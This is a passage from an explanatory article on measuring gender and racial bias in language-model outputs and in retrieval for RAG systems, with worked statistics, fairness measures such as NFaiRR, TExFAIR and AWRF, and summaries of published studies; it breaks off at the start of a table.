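To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can divide the logarithm of the ratio by its standard error, which is roughly the square root of 1/26 + 1/11. This gives 1.08/0.36, or about 3, above the usual threshold of 1.96. But an auditor who tests 1,000 words that don't really differ between groups should expect about 50 to pass that by chance, so testing a whole vocabulary requires a stricter threshold. The standard marked-words method also uses each word's frequency in a background body of text, so that a few uses of a rare word don't produce an extreme score.

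In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) prompted five open models to describe themselves as people from 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. They counted marked words, with men and White people as the comparison groups. They also measured semantic diversity by turning each description into a vector and averaging the distances between all pairs. Low diversity means that a model's descriptions are very similar to each other.

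Descriptions of non-binary characters had more marked words and were less diverse than those of women or men, while descriptions of men were among the most diverse. Descriptions of Middle Eastern and Hispanic characters also tended to have more marked words and be less diverse than those of other ethnic groups. The most common marked words for Black women included "strength" and "resilience", and those for White men included "beer" and "computer". Every prompt was in English, but up to 10.5% of the descriptions and short biographies of Hispanic characters were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other ethnic groups.

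Lutz and colleagues note that not every marked word is a stereotype. The number of marked words also depends on the amount of text, because smaller differences become statistically significant as the sample grows. Counts from audits of different sizes therefore aren't comparable.

Models also produced fewer marked words when the prompt used a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", than when it used a label, such as "a Hispanic woman". Lutz and colleagues recommend considering names, with caution, as a way to reduce stereotyping. But a name is a weaker cue than a label, so some of the improvement may have occurred because the model didn't always recognise the group.

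Diversity can also change during training. In OLMo 3, stories about women were at first more varied than stories about men. Gadhia and colleagues found that each stage of later training increased the variety of stories about men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, but by the last stage there was no significant increase for women, and the stories about men were more varied than those about women.

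### More women, described differently

Developers can increase the number of women in a model's output without changing how the model describes them. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, found this in biographies and character profiles for 63 occupations. Their prompts didn't mention gender. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B all wrote about more women than men on average, even in many male-dominated occupations, though not in manual ones such as plumbing and carpentry.

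To compare the descriptions, Mickel and colleagues generated texts until they had at least 100 about women and 100 about men for each occupation and prompt. This took about 1,000 texts on average. They left out occupations where either gender was too rare. They then found the marked words for each gender, and did the same for texts whose prompts asked for a woman or a man.

Their score shows which of these explicitly gendered vocabularies a set of words resembles. Let *S* be the marked words for women when the prompt doesn't mention gender, *W* the marked words when it asks for a woman, and *M* those when it asks for a man. With each word as a vector, *d*(*S*, *W*) is the average distance from a word in *S* to the closest word in *W*. The score is:

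$$\Delta=d(S,W)-d(S,M)$$

If the average distance is 0.3 to *W* and 0.5 to *M*, the score is −0.2. A negative score means the words are closer to those for explicitly female characters. The researchers computed the same score for men's marked words. In all three models, the women's and men's scores differed significantly, and each gender's words were closer to those for explicit characters of the same gender. On average, this resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5.

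Words about empathy, care and appearance were marked for women in more occupations than for men, and different sports were marked for each gender. Family words were more often marked for men, contrary to the usual stereotype. The researchers chose these categories by hand, which leaves room for judgement. In a later version, Mickel and colleagues used a program to group the words by similarity, and some groups still matched stereotypes, such as describing women as "compassionate" and "empathetic".

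The score uses only words already used differently for women and men, so it doesn't show how often a reader would encounter the difference. A flattering word such as "compassionate" can still reflect a stereotype. If a model calls female surgeons compassionate much more often than otherwise identical male ones, it is adding a trait based on gender.

### Changing only the name

In a counterfactual test, an auditor might send the prompt "Which medical career would suit me?" many times under the same settings, telling the model that the user is named Mary in half the runs and John in the other half. The auditor then scores each answer, for example as 1 if it recommends nursing and 0 if it doesn't.

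The difference between the average scores then has to be compared with the variation between runs. For groups *A* and *B*, let *s̄* be the average score, *v* the variance of the scores, and *n* the number of answers. The test is:

$$D=\bar{s}_A-\bar{s}_B,\qquad z=\frac{D}{\sqrt{v_A/n_A+v_B/n_B}}$$

Suppose 30 of Mary's 100 answers recommend nursing, and 20 of John's 100 do. The difference, *D*, is 0.10. The denominator, the typical difference from chance alone, is 0.061, so *z* is about 1.6 and chance could plausibly explain the gap. If each name had 400 answers with the same percentages, *z* would be 3.3, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

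If no single score captures what matters, an auditor can compare whole answers by the distance between their vectors. Two answers to Mary will also differ from each other, so the auditor subtracts the average distance within each group:

$$\text{excess}=\bar d(A,B)-\tfrac12\left[\bar d(A,A)+\bar d(B,B)\right]$$

Suppose the average distance is 0.42 between an answer to Mary and one to John, 0.40 between two answers to Mary, and 0.38 between two answers to John. The two same-name distances average 0.39, so the excess is 0.03, and almost all of the 0.42 is ordinary variation between answers. The auditor can test the excess by shuffling the names among the answers many times and checking how often one that large appears.

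An audit needs many prompts because the result from one prompt applies only to that prompt, however many times the auditor runs it. Eloundou and colleagues tried the request "suggest 5 simple projects for ece" with the names Ashley and Anthony. ChatGPT could read "ece" as early childhood education or as electrical and computer engineering, and the name affected how often it chose each meaning. Changing "5" to "some" removed the difference.

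### User names in ChatGPT

Eloundou and colleagues (2024) used 1.1 million opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations and sorted most of them into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or giving career advice. They tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, using 30 names to compare women and men and another 320 to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and White users.

The researchers gave GPT-4o, the model judge, a request and two answers, and asked whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. When they revealed which answer went to which group, GPT-4o labelled almost every difference harmful, often even after they swapped the groups. They therefore hid which group received which answer, and ran each pair in both orders in case the order affected the result.

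Some pairs will match a stereotype by chance. If a model suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name, 25% of pairs will match the stereotype and 25% will reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues subtract one rate from the other:

$$h=P(\text{stereotype})-P(\text{reverse stereotype})$$

In this example *h* is zero, as it should be.

On a random sample of English requests, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were highest for story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers also tested four models on selected tasks before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, and found that rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower afterward. They found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race.

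The overall rate is low partly because the user's name is unlikely to matter in many requests, such as sums, so the rates by task are more informative. The judge was more reliable for gender than for race. Its ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but at only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White users. The low rates for racial stereotypes are therefore weaker evidence.

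The stereotype rate also depended on how the model received the name. For GPT-4o mini, it was about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in a profile written by the user. ChatGPT's instructions described such profiles as irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain the gap. An auditor should supply the name the same way the real product does.

### Messages for a chosen audience

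In some uses, the group cue describes the intended reader instead of the user. Islam had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 write short messages to women or men of different ages, promoting either fossil fuels or clean energy. In the main test, each model wrote 440 messages, one for every combination of gender, age group, US region and theme. Because each combination has only one message, the test relies on averages over 220 messages for each gender.

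Islam's Persuasion Bias Index adds three features of a message:

$$\text{PBI}=\frac{H-L}{H+L}+\frac{C-U}{C+U}+0.1\,I$$

*H* and *L* count verbs that present someone as more or less in control, *C* and *U* count markers of certainty ("will") and uncertainty ("might"), and *I* counts commands. A message with three high-control verbs, one low-control verb, one "will", one "might" and two commands scores 0.5 + 0 + 0.2, or 0.7.

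| Model | Messages for men | Messages for women | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model treated both audiences alike. The clearest pattern is in certainty, which was significantly higher in all three models' messages for men. The other features were less consistent, and Mistral used more commands in messages for women. The index had little correlation with sentiment, so a sentiment score would have missed most of these differences.

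These prompts asked the models to tailor their messages, so some difference was part of the task. The results can't show that a model would address women less assertively if it weren't asked to tailor its message. Islam also measured wording rather than persuasion, and a hedged message may persuade some readers better than a forceful one.

### Writing style instead of names

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing names can't reveal bias related to how people write. Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested for this bias in *It's How You Ask*. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One version used features more common in women's writing: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" and "our", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other was more direct and used "I" and "my".

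They sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model. Responses to the women-associated style were generally easier to read and used shorter words, but the results varied by model and measure. For example, GPT-4 wrote shorter emails in response to this style, but its job applications did not differ significantly in length. Its emails also had a more varied vocabulary, which counts as greater complexity. Responses to the women-associated style were less formal for all three kinds of document, but no less polite or confident.

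The models might have been copying the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field found that a request's complexity explained at most 34% of the variation in the response's complexity, and usually much less. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Van Koevering as saying that mirroring accounted for "a third or less". But this is a share of the variation among all responses, which also differ in topic and length, so copying could still explain most of the gap between the two styles.

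The rewriting may also have changed the request. In one example, "Compose an email" became "Let's compose an email together", and the model began its reply by chatting with the user. If the formality score included that opening, it partly measured text that was not part of the email. Human raters judged that 95% of a sample of rewrites kept the original task, but found them somewhat less realistic than real requests. The rewrites also combined uncommon features. In one large collection of real chats, hedges appeared in about 5% of full-sentence requests and tag questions in less than 1%, so the effect on a typical user is probably smaller than the measured one.

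Van Koevering and Field also added "Sign off as" and a common man's or woman's name to each request, with virtually no effect. They suggest that models may treat writing style as a proxy for gender. The experiment doesn't establish this, since a model could respond to "maybe" without associating it with women. The cause may not matter to users, because if women hedge more and hedging leads to less formal emails, women will get less formal emails on average, even from a system that ignores gender. Whether that is worse depends on the email, because plain language is often an advantage.

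### What else a name signals

A counterfactual test assumes that changing the name changes only the group, but a name can also suggest class, age, religion or region. If an audit compares Mildred with Jayden, and only Mildred gets advice about pensions, the model may be responding to age instead of gender. Surnames are unreliable both as group labels and as cues. Lutz and colleagues found that models sometimes interpreted surnames common among Black Americans as French, and one model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris.

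Auditors can reduce the problem by using many names and matching them on other traits, such as typical birth year. Eloundou and colleagues compared Black and White names only within the same gender. Auditors should also check how much answers vary between names within each group, because a thousand answers each for Mary and John provide evidence about only one name per gender.

A prompt can also state the group directly, as in "I am a woman". This removes the ambiguity, but few users introduce themselves that way, and results from Lutz and colleagues suggest that explicit labels provoke stronger stereotypes. A gap is more convincing when it appears with both names and labels.

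For some purposes, the auditor doesn't need to separate the traits a name suggests, such as race and class. Eloundou and colleagues cite an experiment in which fictitious job applications with White-sounding names, such as Emily and Greg, received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. An applicant called Lakisha is harmed whether employers react to the race or the class they infer from her name, and so is a chatbot user who gets a worse answer for either reason. The auditor can report that people with these names are treated differently, but needs names better matched on other traits to attribute the gap to race alone.

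### When answers should differ

The right answer sometimes depends on the user's sex, as it does for questions about the military draft or cancer screening. Eloundou and colleagues found relatively high rates of racial stereotyping in restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. These cases are harder to judge because some users might welcome the suggestion and others might resent it.

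One solution is to score harm or quality, as Eloundou and colleagues did, instead of counting every difference. Readers may then disagree about what counts as harm, but they can at least examine the judge's instructions. Auditors can also decide before the test which prompts call for different answers.

Lutz and colleagues set different standards for different tasks. They argue that a model should not make people's self-descriptions differ solely because of race or gender, so they treated marked words as a fault. For survey questions, they expected groups to differ and compared the model's answers with those of real Americans from each group. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did badly by both standards, producing the most marked words in self-descriptions and giving survey answers that were further from the real ones than random answers would have been.

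## How is representation measured in a list of retrieved passages?

Retrieval can introduce a skew into a RAG system before the language model generates any text. For example, the retriever might return five passages about men for a request about notable chemists. Auditors therefore score the retrieved list itself, mostly with measures built for search engines.

Some of these measures depend on whom each passage is about, and others on how gendered its wording is. *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* (Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl, 2021) gives an example where the two differ. One of the top results for "how important is a governor?" calls a governor "the little president that implements the law" and uses "he" throughout. The passage isn't about any particular man, so an auditor who labels passages by subject would give it no gender, while a word count would record it as entirely male.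 Word counts suit questions like this one, where the text may assume a governor is a man, while subject labels suit requests for people, such as chemists.

### Gendered words in search results

In *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) used word counts to test whether newer search technology made gender skew worse. They compared six neural rankers with a baseline, BM25, an older formula that scores a passage mainly by how often it contains the query's words. Neural rankers learn relevance from examples and can match a query to a passage that uses different words. They reordered passages that BM25 had found in MS MARCO, a public collection of 8.8 million web passages with real questions from Bing users.

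The simplest version of their measure, rank bias (RaB), checks each passage for any of 32 male words and any of 32 female words. For the top passages of a list:

$$\text{RaB}=\text{share with a male word}-\text{share with a female word}$$

If six of the top ten passages contain a male word and four contain a female word, the rank bias is 0.2. A positive score means the passages lean towards men. The score for a ranker is the average over all queries.

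A question about a king should return passages with male words, so the researchers needed queries that don't refer to gender. They collected the queries whose results leaned most strongly towards either gender, had crowd workers classify them, and kept the 1,765 that the workers judged non-gendered, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect".

All seven rankers were biased towards men. In the top ten passages, BM25's rank bias was 0.039, while two versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 0.056 and 0.052. The neural rankers were more biased towards men than BM25 in 92 of 96 comparisons across several list lengths and versions of the measure.

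The pattern is consistent, but the differences are small. With BM25, passages containing a male word outnumbered those containing a female word by 3.9 percentage points, and the larger of the two BERT figures is 5.6 points. As Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge, the measure also doesn't account for the mix of words in the collection, so it can't show how much of the lean any ranker would inherit from it. And because scores can be positive or negative, opposite leans cancel out, as they do in GPT-3's average bias score. Researchers still use the measure, and *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) reports it for the same 1,765 queries.

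### Neutral passages or a balanced list?

In 2021, Rekabsaz and colleagues proposed a measure without signs, called NFaiRR (normalised fairness of retrieval results). It starts with a neutrality score for each passage. If a passage contains *F* female words and *M* male words, its neutrality is:

$$\omega=1-\frac{|F-M|}{F+M}$$

A passage with six female words and four male ones scores 0.8, and one with words of a single gender scores 0. But in the experiments, a passage with at most one gendered word counted as fully neutral and scored 1. NFaiRR adds up the scores, giving more weight to passages near the top of the list, and divides the total by the highest one possible from any ordering of a larger set of candidate passages. The result ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is fairer.

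Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*, object that this method doesn't account for balance between passages. For example, if half the results for "who is the best football player" describe women and the other half describe men, and each passage uses words of only one gender, every neutrality score is 0. NFaiRR is then also 0, the same as for a list entirely about men.

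Their alternative, TExFAIR (term exposure-based fairness), pools the gendered words across the whole list before comparing them. Each word counts for more if it takes up a larger fraction of its passage and if that passage ranks higher. With *p* as each gender's share of this weighted total:

$$\text{TExFAIR}=1-R\left(\left|p_F-\tfrac12\right|+\left|p_M-\tfrac12\right|\right)$$

*R* is the fraction of the list's total position weight that belongs to passages with at least one gendered word. It prevents a stray word from dominating the score. If the only gendered word in ten passages is a single "he" in the last one, the male share is 100%, and without *R* the list would score 0. But the last passage has only about 6% of the position weight, so *R* is about 0.06 and the list scores about 0.94.

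The two measures often disagree about which queries have fair results. For each ranker, Abolghasemi and colleagues found a correlation of between 0.34 and 0.55 between their scores across queries. The better measure depends on the query. A passage can explain what a governor does without assuming a gender, so it is reasonable to score neutral passages higher, as NFaiRR does. This makes little sense for a query about football players, where a useful passage has to be about someone. But NFaiRR has an advantage when a reader opens only the top result, because that reader gets no benefit from balance further down.

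In *On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures*, Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022) found that existing measures may be neither consistent nor robust, and often capture different psychological characteristics of the text. In *Measuring Bias in Search Results Through Retrieval List Comparison*, Ratz, Schedl and colleagues (2024) re-examined the word-based measures and proposed a new framework, partly because gender-related tendencies in documents are hard to capture.

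### Are neural rankers more biased or less?

The change of measure reversed the 2020 finding. The neural rankers now looked fairer than BM25, with two small versions of BERT scoring 0.852 and 0.854 on NFaiRR and BM25 scoring 0.786. Rekabsaz and colleagues had also changed the queries, using 215 for which two researchers agreed that biased results would be socially harmful, and had expanded the word lists to 158 words per gender, including first names.

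The new queries don't explain the reversal, because Abolghasemi and colleagues tested ten neural rankers on both the 215 queries and the older, larger set, and nearly all were significantly fairer than BM25 on both NFaiRR and TExFAIR. A more likely reason is that opposite leans cancel out in rank bias, while the newer measures penalise a lean in either direction. BM25 may return more lopsided lists for individual queries, some male and some female, that partly offset each other in the average. If so, the neural rankers' results could lean more male on average yet be more balanced on a typical query.

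Being fairer than BM25 is a modest standard. Rekabsaz and colleagues calculated the expected fairness score from randomly shuffling the 200 candidate passages for each of the 215 queries. The result, 0.948, was higher than the score of every ranker they tested, including versions of BERT that they had trained to ignore gender. Random order is useless for search, but the comparison separates the ranker's effect on the score from that of the candidates.

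A skewed list also doesn't establish that the ranker responds to gender. Abolghasemi and colleagues swapped the gendered words and names throughout the collection, reran BM25 and three neural rerankers, and compared the old and new lists on a scale where 1 means identical. BM25's lists changed least, with similarities of about 0.97 to 0.98, although its original results were the most skewed. The neural rerankers' lists scored between 0.95 and 0.98. BM25 ranks passages by matching the query's words, and these queries contain few gendered words, so the swap has little effect on its rankings. The researchers caution that swapping "he" and "she" can't remove subtler associations, such as a neural ranker's link between "nurse" and women.

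### How much exposure does each place give?

For a list of people, an auditor can label each passage by its subject and ask how much exposure each group receives. People searching the web tend to look at the top results first, so researchers usually give each place a weight that falls with its rank. A common choice is:

$$w_r=\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Suppose a retriever returns five biographies of chemists, with men in the first three places and women in the fourth and fifth. The weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, which add up to 2.95. The women's passages have a combined weight of 0.82, or 28% of the total, although women have 40% of the places. If they moved to the first two places, their exposure would rise to 55%.

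No standard rule determines how steeply the weights should fall. The TREC Fair Ranking Track, the competition Ekstrand and colleagues ran, gives the first two places equal weight. The weights in Rekabsaz and Schedl's average rank bias (ARaB) fall much faster. ARaB averages the rank bias of the top passage, the top two, the top three and so on, so the first passage affects every value in the average and the last affects only one.

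| Weights | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 | Women's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 1/log₂(rank + 1) | 34% | 21% | 17% | 15% | 13% | 28% |
| TREC track | 28% | 28% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 26% |
| Average rank bias | 46% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 4% | 13% |

Women's exposure in the same list therefore ranges from 13% to 40%. These weights are all assumptions about a human reader, and a language model that receives all five passages at once may use the passages quite differently. Raj and Ekstrand (2022), in *Measuring fairness in ranked results*, put several fair-ranking measures into a common notation, ran them on three tasks, and tested how much such design choices matter. An auditor can run a small version of this test by reporting the result under two or three sets of weights.

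### Attention-weighted rank fairness

Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) turns these exposures into a score. The auditor adds up the position weights for each group, divides by the total to get exposure shares *p*, and compares them with target shares *q*. In the version that the TREC track uses, the comparison is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no group in common:

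$$\text{AWRF}=1-\frac12\sum_i\left(p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}\right),\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

A group with a share of zero adds nothing to the corresponding term. In the five-passage example, the exposure shares are 0.72 for men and 0.28 for women. When these are compared with equal shares, the midpoints *m* are 0.61 and 0.39, the divergence is 0.04, and AWRF is 0.96.

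| List | Women's exposure | Total variation distance | AWRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in places 4 and 5 | 28% | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| A woman in place 5 only | 13% | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| No women | 0% | 0.50 | 0.69 |

AWRF can look high even when a list is very unbalanced. With two groups and equal targets, it can't go below 0.69, the score of a list with no women, because an all-male list still overlaps with half of the target. The divergence also grows slowly at first. The original list, which scores 0.96, is 45% of the way to the worst possible result by total variation distance but only 12% by Jensen-Shannon divergence.

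Word-based scores for the same list could be very different. If every passage had the same proportion of gendered words, all matching its subject, the list would score 0 on NFaiRR and 0.55 on TExFAIR. Some software returns the square root of the divergence (the Jensen-Shannon distance), and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.80. An auditor who reports AWRF should state which version it is, the lowest possible score, and each group's exposure.

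### The TREC collection and its target

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a long-running series of search evaluations organised by NIST. Its Fair Ranking Track simulated a search tool for Wikipedia's volunteer editors, who form groups called WikiProjects to improve articles on a topic. Editors are less likely to improve articles they rarely come across, so an unfair ranking could prolong gaps in Wikipedia's coverage.

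The 2022 collection held about 6.5 million English Wikipedia articles. Of these, 1,495,647 were about men, 353,933 were about women and 571 had another gender label, so women made up about 19% of the biographies. The remaining 4.6 million had no gender label, mostly because they weren't about a person. Each query was a list of keywords from a real or hypothetical WikiProject.

Ekstrand and colleagues didn't want to reward systems for reproducing Wikipedia's biases, or to ignore real differences in how many relevant articles each group has. For each query, they therefore averaged the mix among relevant articles with an outside share:

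$$q=\tfrac12\left(\text{share of relevant articles}+\text{outside share}\right)$$

The outside share was equal across genders and, for geography, followed the distribution of world population. For attributes such as occupation, the target was based only on the mix among relevant articles.

The effect varies widely between queries. Calculated from the published gender targets, women's share of the people in the relevant biographies was about a third for one query, which had a target of 41%. For another query, mostly about athletes, women's share was only about 2%, but the target was 26%. A system could approach that target only by moving many of the few relevant articles about women towards the top. The 26% target would be too high for someone who thinks exposure should follow relevance and too low for someone who favors parity.

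The results in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) suggest that systems can improve exposure without losing much relevance. The track measured relevance with nDCG, which is higher when relevant articles rank near the top and has a maximum of 1. The entry with the highest nDCG scored 0.217 on relevance and 0.66 on AWRF, while the overall winner scored 0.207 on relevance and 0.83 on AWRF.

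AWRF scores are comparable only when the groups, target and list length are the same. Scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.83 in 2021 and from 0.44 to 0.52 in 2022, but the drop doesn't show that systems became less fair, because the groups changed. The 2021 score covered only gender and continent, while the 2022 score used millions of combined groups, far too many for one list to match closely.

A single list also has to rank one article above another, even when both are equally relevant. If one is about a man and the other about a woman, the common weights give 61% of the exposure to the one ranked first. Another of the track's tasks therefore asked for 100 rankings per query and compared each group's average exposure with the target, so a system could be fair by alternating the order.

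### What if the relevance judgements are biased?

Half of the track's target depends on which articles count as relevant. Other measures depend entirely on relevance, because they define fair exposure as exposure proportional to relevance. If the relevance judgements favour men, a skew towards men will count as fair under these measures.

The relevance judgements for 2022 came from the articles that WikiProject volunteers had tagged. Ekstrand and colleagues warn that the tags are almost certainly incomplete for nearly every project, and that the size of the gap is hard to measure. Suppose Wikipedia has 100 relevant articles about male chemists and 100 about female chemists, and volunteers have tagged 90 of the articles about men and 60 of those about women. Articles about women then make up 40% of those marked relevant, so a target based only on relevance would be 40% instead of 50%. The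 track's averaged target would be 45%, which halves the error.

Checking the relevance judgements, for example by having people assess a sample of untagged articles about each group, is better than ignoring relevance. An article about a woman who has nothing to do with the topic helps neither the editor nor the women who should have appeared.

Rekabsaz and colleagues ran a partial check on MS MARCO's relevance judgements. They moved the passages that people had judged relevant to the top of each list and measured NFaiRR again. For the 215 queries, BM25's score rose by 0.023 and the standard BERT rankers' by 0.006, but scores fell for the versions trained to ignore gender. They found no consistent pattern, so this experiment gives little reason to think the judgements caused the skew.

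### Does reasoning make a reranker fairer?

Some recent rerankers write out their reasoning about a passage before judging its relevance. The reasoning might help them detect a one-sided list, or it might give stereotypes more opportunity to affect their judgments. In *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) tested three reasoning and three non-reasoning rerankers on the TREC 2022 data, which researchers have also used to test RAG systems.

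They had GPT-4o-mini turn the keywords into natural phrases, such as "basic overview of sailing and types of sailboats". Each reranker then reordered the top 500 articles from BM25, and the researchers scored the new top ten. They repeated the test with candidate lists of mostly relevant articles, so that differences in relevance would matter less. The last column gives AWRF for that test.

| Reranker | Reasoning | nDCG | AWRF | AWRF, mostly relevant candidates |
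|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original order) | – | 0.540 | 0.336 | 0.352 |
| RankZephyr | No | 0.760 | 0.338 | 0.353 |
| RankLLaMA | No | 0.526 | 0.337 | 0.345 |
| MonoT5 | No | 0.721 | 0.343 | 0.345 |
| ReasonRank | Yes | 0.712 | 0.338 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-Reranker | Yes | 0.617 | 0.337 | 0.350 |
| Rank1 | Yes | 0.721 | 0.344 | 0.348 |

Reranking usually improved relevance a lot but barely changed AWRF, with or without reasoning. Rewriting the queries likewise raised BM25's nDCG from 0.247 to 0.540 but left AWRF almost unchanged, at 0.336 compared with 0.338 before. Samuel and colleagues conclude that reasoning neither improves nor harms fairness. They point out that developers trained these rerankers only to judge relevance, and that a reranker can't add articles that the first search missed.

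The conclusion may be right, but AWRF is an insensitive measure here. The researchers counted two scores as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.05, and every AWRF score, across all rerankers and starting lists, fell between 0.333 and 0.353, so any two would count as equivalent. The score also combined eight attributes, and ten articles can cover only a tiny fraction of the resulting groups. A reranker could substantially change women's exposure without changing this score much.

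The results for single attributes are more informative, but Samuel and colleagues report them as AWRF multiplied by nDCG. On mostly relevant candidates, RankLLaMA had the lowest gender score of the six, 0.81, and Rank1 had the highest, 0.94. But RankLLaMA's nDCG was only 0.825, and dividing by it gives a gender AWRF of roughly 0.98, the highest of the six. The same calculation gives about 0.94 for Rank1 and between about 0.90 and 0.97 for the other four, with no clear advantage for reasoning.

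Geography had the lowest scores. No reranker exceeded 0.83 for the region an article is about, even with nearly perfect relevance, whereas the best score for the first letter of the title was 0.97. Samuel and colleagues suggest that articles often don't state their geography, so rerankers can't use it. The number of categories probably matters too, since the track sorts titles into four alphabetical groups but uses 20 world regions. If the target were equal shares for 20 regions, ten articles from ten different regions would score at most 0.69, the same as a list with no women would score if the target were equal shares for two genders.

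## Does retrieval make the answer more skewed?

Whether retrieval makes an answer more skewed depends on what the model would have written without it. Researchers who have compared answers with and without retrieval have found increases in skew, decreases, and almost no change.

### Tracing a skew to its source

An auditor can find where a skew comes from by running the same requests with retrieval switched off and comparing those answers with the retrieved passages, the full system's answers and the cited sources. The table shows the share of women among the people named, for two hypothetical systems that list notable chemists.

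| Measured at | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30% | 30% |
| Retrieved passages | 20% | 20% |
| Full system's answers | 21% | 29% |
| Cited sources | 20% | 20% |

In system A, retrieval lowered women's share of the people named from 30% to 21%. In system B, retrieval had almost no effect, although its passages and citations look just like A's. B's model takes many names from memory, and its citations don't show those names.

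Even in system A, the close match between passages and answers could be a coincidence. To test this, the auditor can swap in passages of which half are about women and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If women's share of the answers then rises from 21% to 45%, a 30-point change in the passages has produced a 24-point change in the answers, which is about 80% as large.

### A linear model of the whole system

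Kim and colleagues measured this carry-through in six models released in 2024. They scored a text +1 if it gave information about a woman but no man, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if it mentioned both or neither, and then averaged the scores. If every text scores +1 or −1, an average of *b* corresponds to this share of women:

$$w=\frac{1+b}{2}$$

A score of −0.25 therefore means 37.5% women. The conversion fails if many texts score 0. For instance, 45 passages about men, 20 about women and 35 about both or neither also average −0.25, but only 31% of the passages about a single gender are about women.

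The test had 145 questions that either a man's or a woman's name could answer correctly, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" Each model had to give one name, first from memory and then with one retrieved passage. The last column converts the scores, assuming that every answer names one man or one woman.

| Model | Score alone | Score with retrieval | Women's share, alone and with retrieval |
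|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | 24.0%, 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.61 | −0.56 | 19.5%, 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | 21.5%, 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.53 | −0.51 | 23.5%, 24.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 24.5%, 24.0% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.67 | −0.66 | 16.5%, 17.0% |

Retrieval moved three models' answers towards men and three towards women, even though the passages scored −0.25, less male than any model's answers without retrieval. The largest change, 0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B, amounts to about seven of the 145 answers switching from a woman to a man.

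To explain how the parts combine, Kim and colleagues propose a linear model:

$$R=s\,E+L+\varepsilon$$

*R* is the score of the full system, *E* the score of the passages that the embedder fetches, and *L* the score of the model alone. The sensitivity, *s*, is the fraction of a change in the passages that carries through to the answers. The error term, *ε*, covers everything else, such as passages that don't help with the question.

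The researchers then trained versions of the embedder to fetch more passages about women, chose 20 that covered a wide range of scores, and connected each one to all six models. As *E* rose, *R* rose with it in a roughly straight line. Setting *R* to zero gives the passage score at which the whole system is neutral:

$$E^{*}=-\frac{L+\varepsilon}{s}$$

For balanced answers, Llama 3.1 8B needed passages that scored 0.38, or 69% women if every passage has a label. The two larger Llama models needed 0.34 and 0.32, and Gemma 2 27B needed 0.38. A neutral embedder was not enough because the models' own lean towards men remained. A straight line through the two published points for Llama 3.1 8B puts the system at about −0.37, or 31% women, when the passages score 0.

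The line describes the results well, but the equation explains their cause less convincingly. The same two points give Llama 3.1 8B a sensitivity of about 0.98. Without an error term, the equation then predicts a system score of −0.77, but the measured score was −0.62. This error of 0.15 is systematic, because the same calculation for the other three models gives errors of 0.20 to 0.29 in the same direction. One likely reason is that the equation adds the model's entire lean to that of the passages, although an answer with one name has to come from one or the other. The equation therefore can't replace a measurement of the full system.

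### Choosing between a woman and a man

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, used Wikipedia articles from the TREC collection to pair a woman with a man, and asked which of them was relevant to a topic. As in Park and colleagues, the answer choices were either person, both, neither or "insufficient information". There were 4,800 questions for each of four scenarios: both people were relevant, neither was, only the woman was, or only the man was.

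The researchers tested the main model, Llama 3 8B from April 2024, alone and with five retrieval methods. In the table, a positive gap means the model chose women more often. "Basic retrieval" gives the model the top five passages unchanged.

| Relevant people | Gap measured | Model alone | Basic retrieval | Range over five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
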